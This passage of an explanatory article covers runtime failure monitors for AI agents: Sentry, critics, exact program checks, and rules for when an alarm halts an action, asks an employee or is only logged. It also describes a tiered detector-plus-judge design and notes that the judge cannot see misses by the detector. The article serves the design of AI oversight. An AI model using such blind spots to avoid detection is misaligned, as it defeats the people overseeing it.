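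Sentry also reacts to a problem that has already appeared, while the critic predicts one, often before the agent has done much. On the factual questions, every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues traced affected a run that had the right answer within the first two steps. Interrupting an agent before an invalid action disrupts little, because the action would have failed anyway. Sentry fixed 92.6% of these invalid actions.

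The content of the message probably matters too. The critic's standard warning was only that the action might lead to failure and that the agent should reconsider, whereas Sentry's messages describe what is wrong. However, nobody has tested the two systems on the same tasks, and more detail doesn't always help. When Vasudev and colleagues had the agent's own model write a more specific warning, MiniMax's success rate fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

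Sentry also disrupts good runs. The researchers copied 200 runs at the moment Sentry was about to give advice, then continued each with and without it. The run with advice scored higher in 74 cases, the same in 101 and lower in 25. Without the check for whether help is needed, the agent did worse than with no help (see the table).

Exact checks avoid most of this trade-off. Dubey used programs to recompute an agent's stated total from its tool results and confirm that it had made every required call. When a check failed, the harness returned the agent to an earlier step and told it which check had failed. This raised success from 52% to 73% in 120 runs and broke no correct run, because the checks flagged none. When *d* is zero, any rescue is a gain, however rarely the agent fails. Rerunning the failed runs from the same step fixed 45% of them when the agent was told which check had failed,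 and 16% when it wasn't.

### When an alarm should stop an action, ask a person or only be logged

Instead of sending an alarm to the agent, a monitor can halt the run or pass it to a person, as Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes. According to the paper, the need for such monitors depends on the stakes of an action, whether it can be reversed, and the agent's *affordances*, meaning what its design allows it to do. The paper's examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages.

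For the online shop, stakes and reversibility suggest the following responses:

| Action | Stakes | Reversible? | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a customer's records | High | No | Stop the action, even if most alarms are false |
| Refund $60 | Moderate | Seldom | Hold the refund and ask an employee, if alarms are right often enough |
| Change who may see customer files | High | The setting is, but a leak is not | Hold the change and ask an employee |
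| Add a tag to a support ticket | Low | Yes | Log it for later review |

Whether to ask about the refund depends on the detector's precision. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $60, a review costs $5 of an employee's time, and the employee always recognises a mistake. If a quarter of alarms are right, each review saves $15 on average, which is more than it costs. If only 6% are right, it saves $3.60, which is less than it costs. The same detector could still be useful for refunds of $600, where each review would save $36 on average.

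Holding an action for approval also avoids most of the disruption that Vasudev and colleagues measured. If the employee approves the refund, the harness runs the original call and the agent continues without receiving a warning. Waiting for approval causes a delay, which matters more for some jobs than others. Stopping the agent entirely needs more care, because an agent stopped after cancelling a customer's old flight but before booking the new one leaves the customer worse off than if it had finished.

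An agent's affordances can make a small action serious. A wrong note is easy to delete, but if the agent has permanent memory, the note may affect many later runs before anyone finds it. One such note silenced Wu's assistant for 13 hours.

The timing of the alarm also limits the possible responses. A detector that uses the total number of steps or the total time, as Pathak and colleagues' does, can classify a run only after it has ended. By then the refund has gone out, so the alarm can lead to a review or a correction but can't stop the refund.

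Partnership on AI warns that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people who receive its alarms. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) therefore recommend concentrating monitoring on high-stakes work. They also point to Anthropic, which cut the computing overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. The shop could similarly run a light detector on every run and have a stronger judge read the flagged ones, so that employees receive only the alarms the judge confirms, but the judge would never see a wrong refund that the detector missed.
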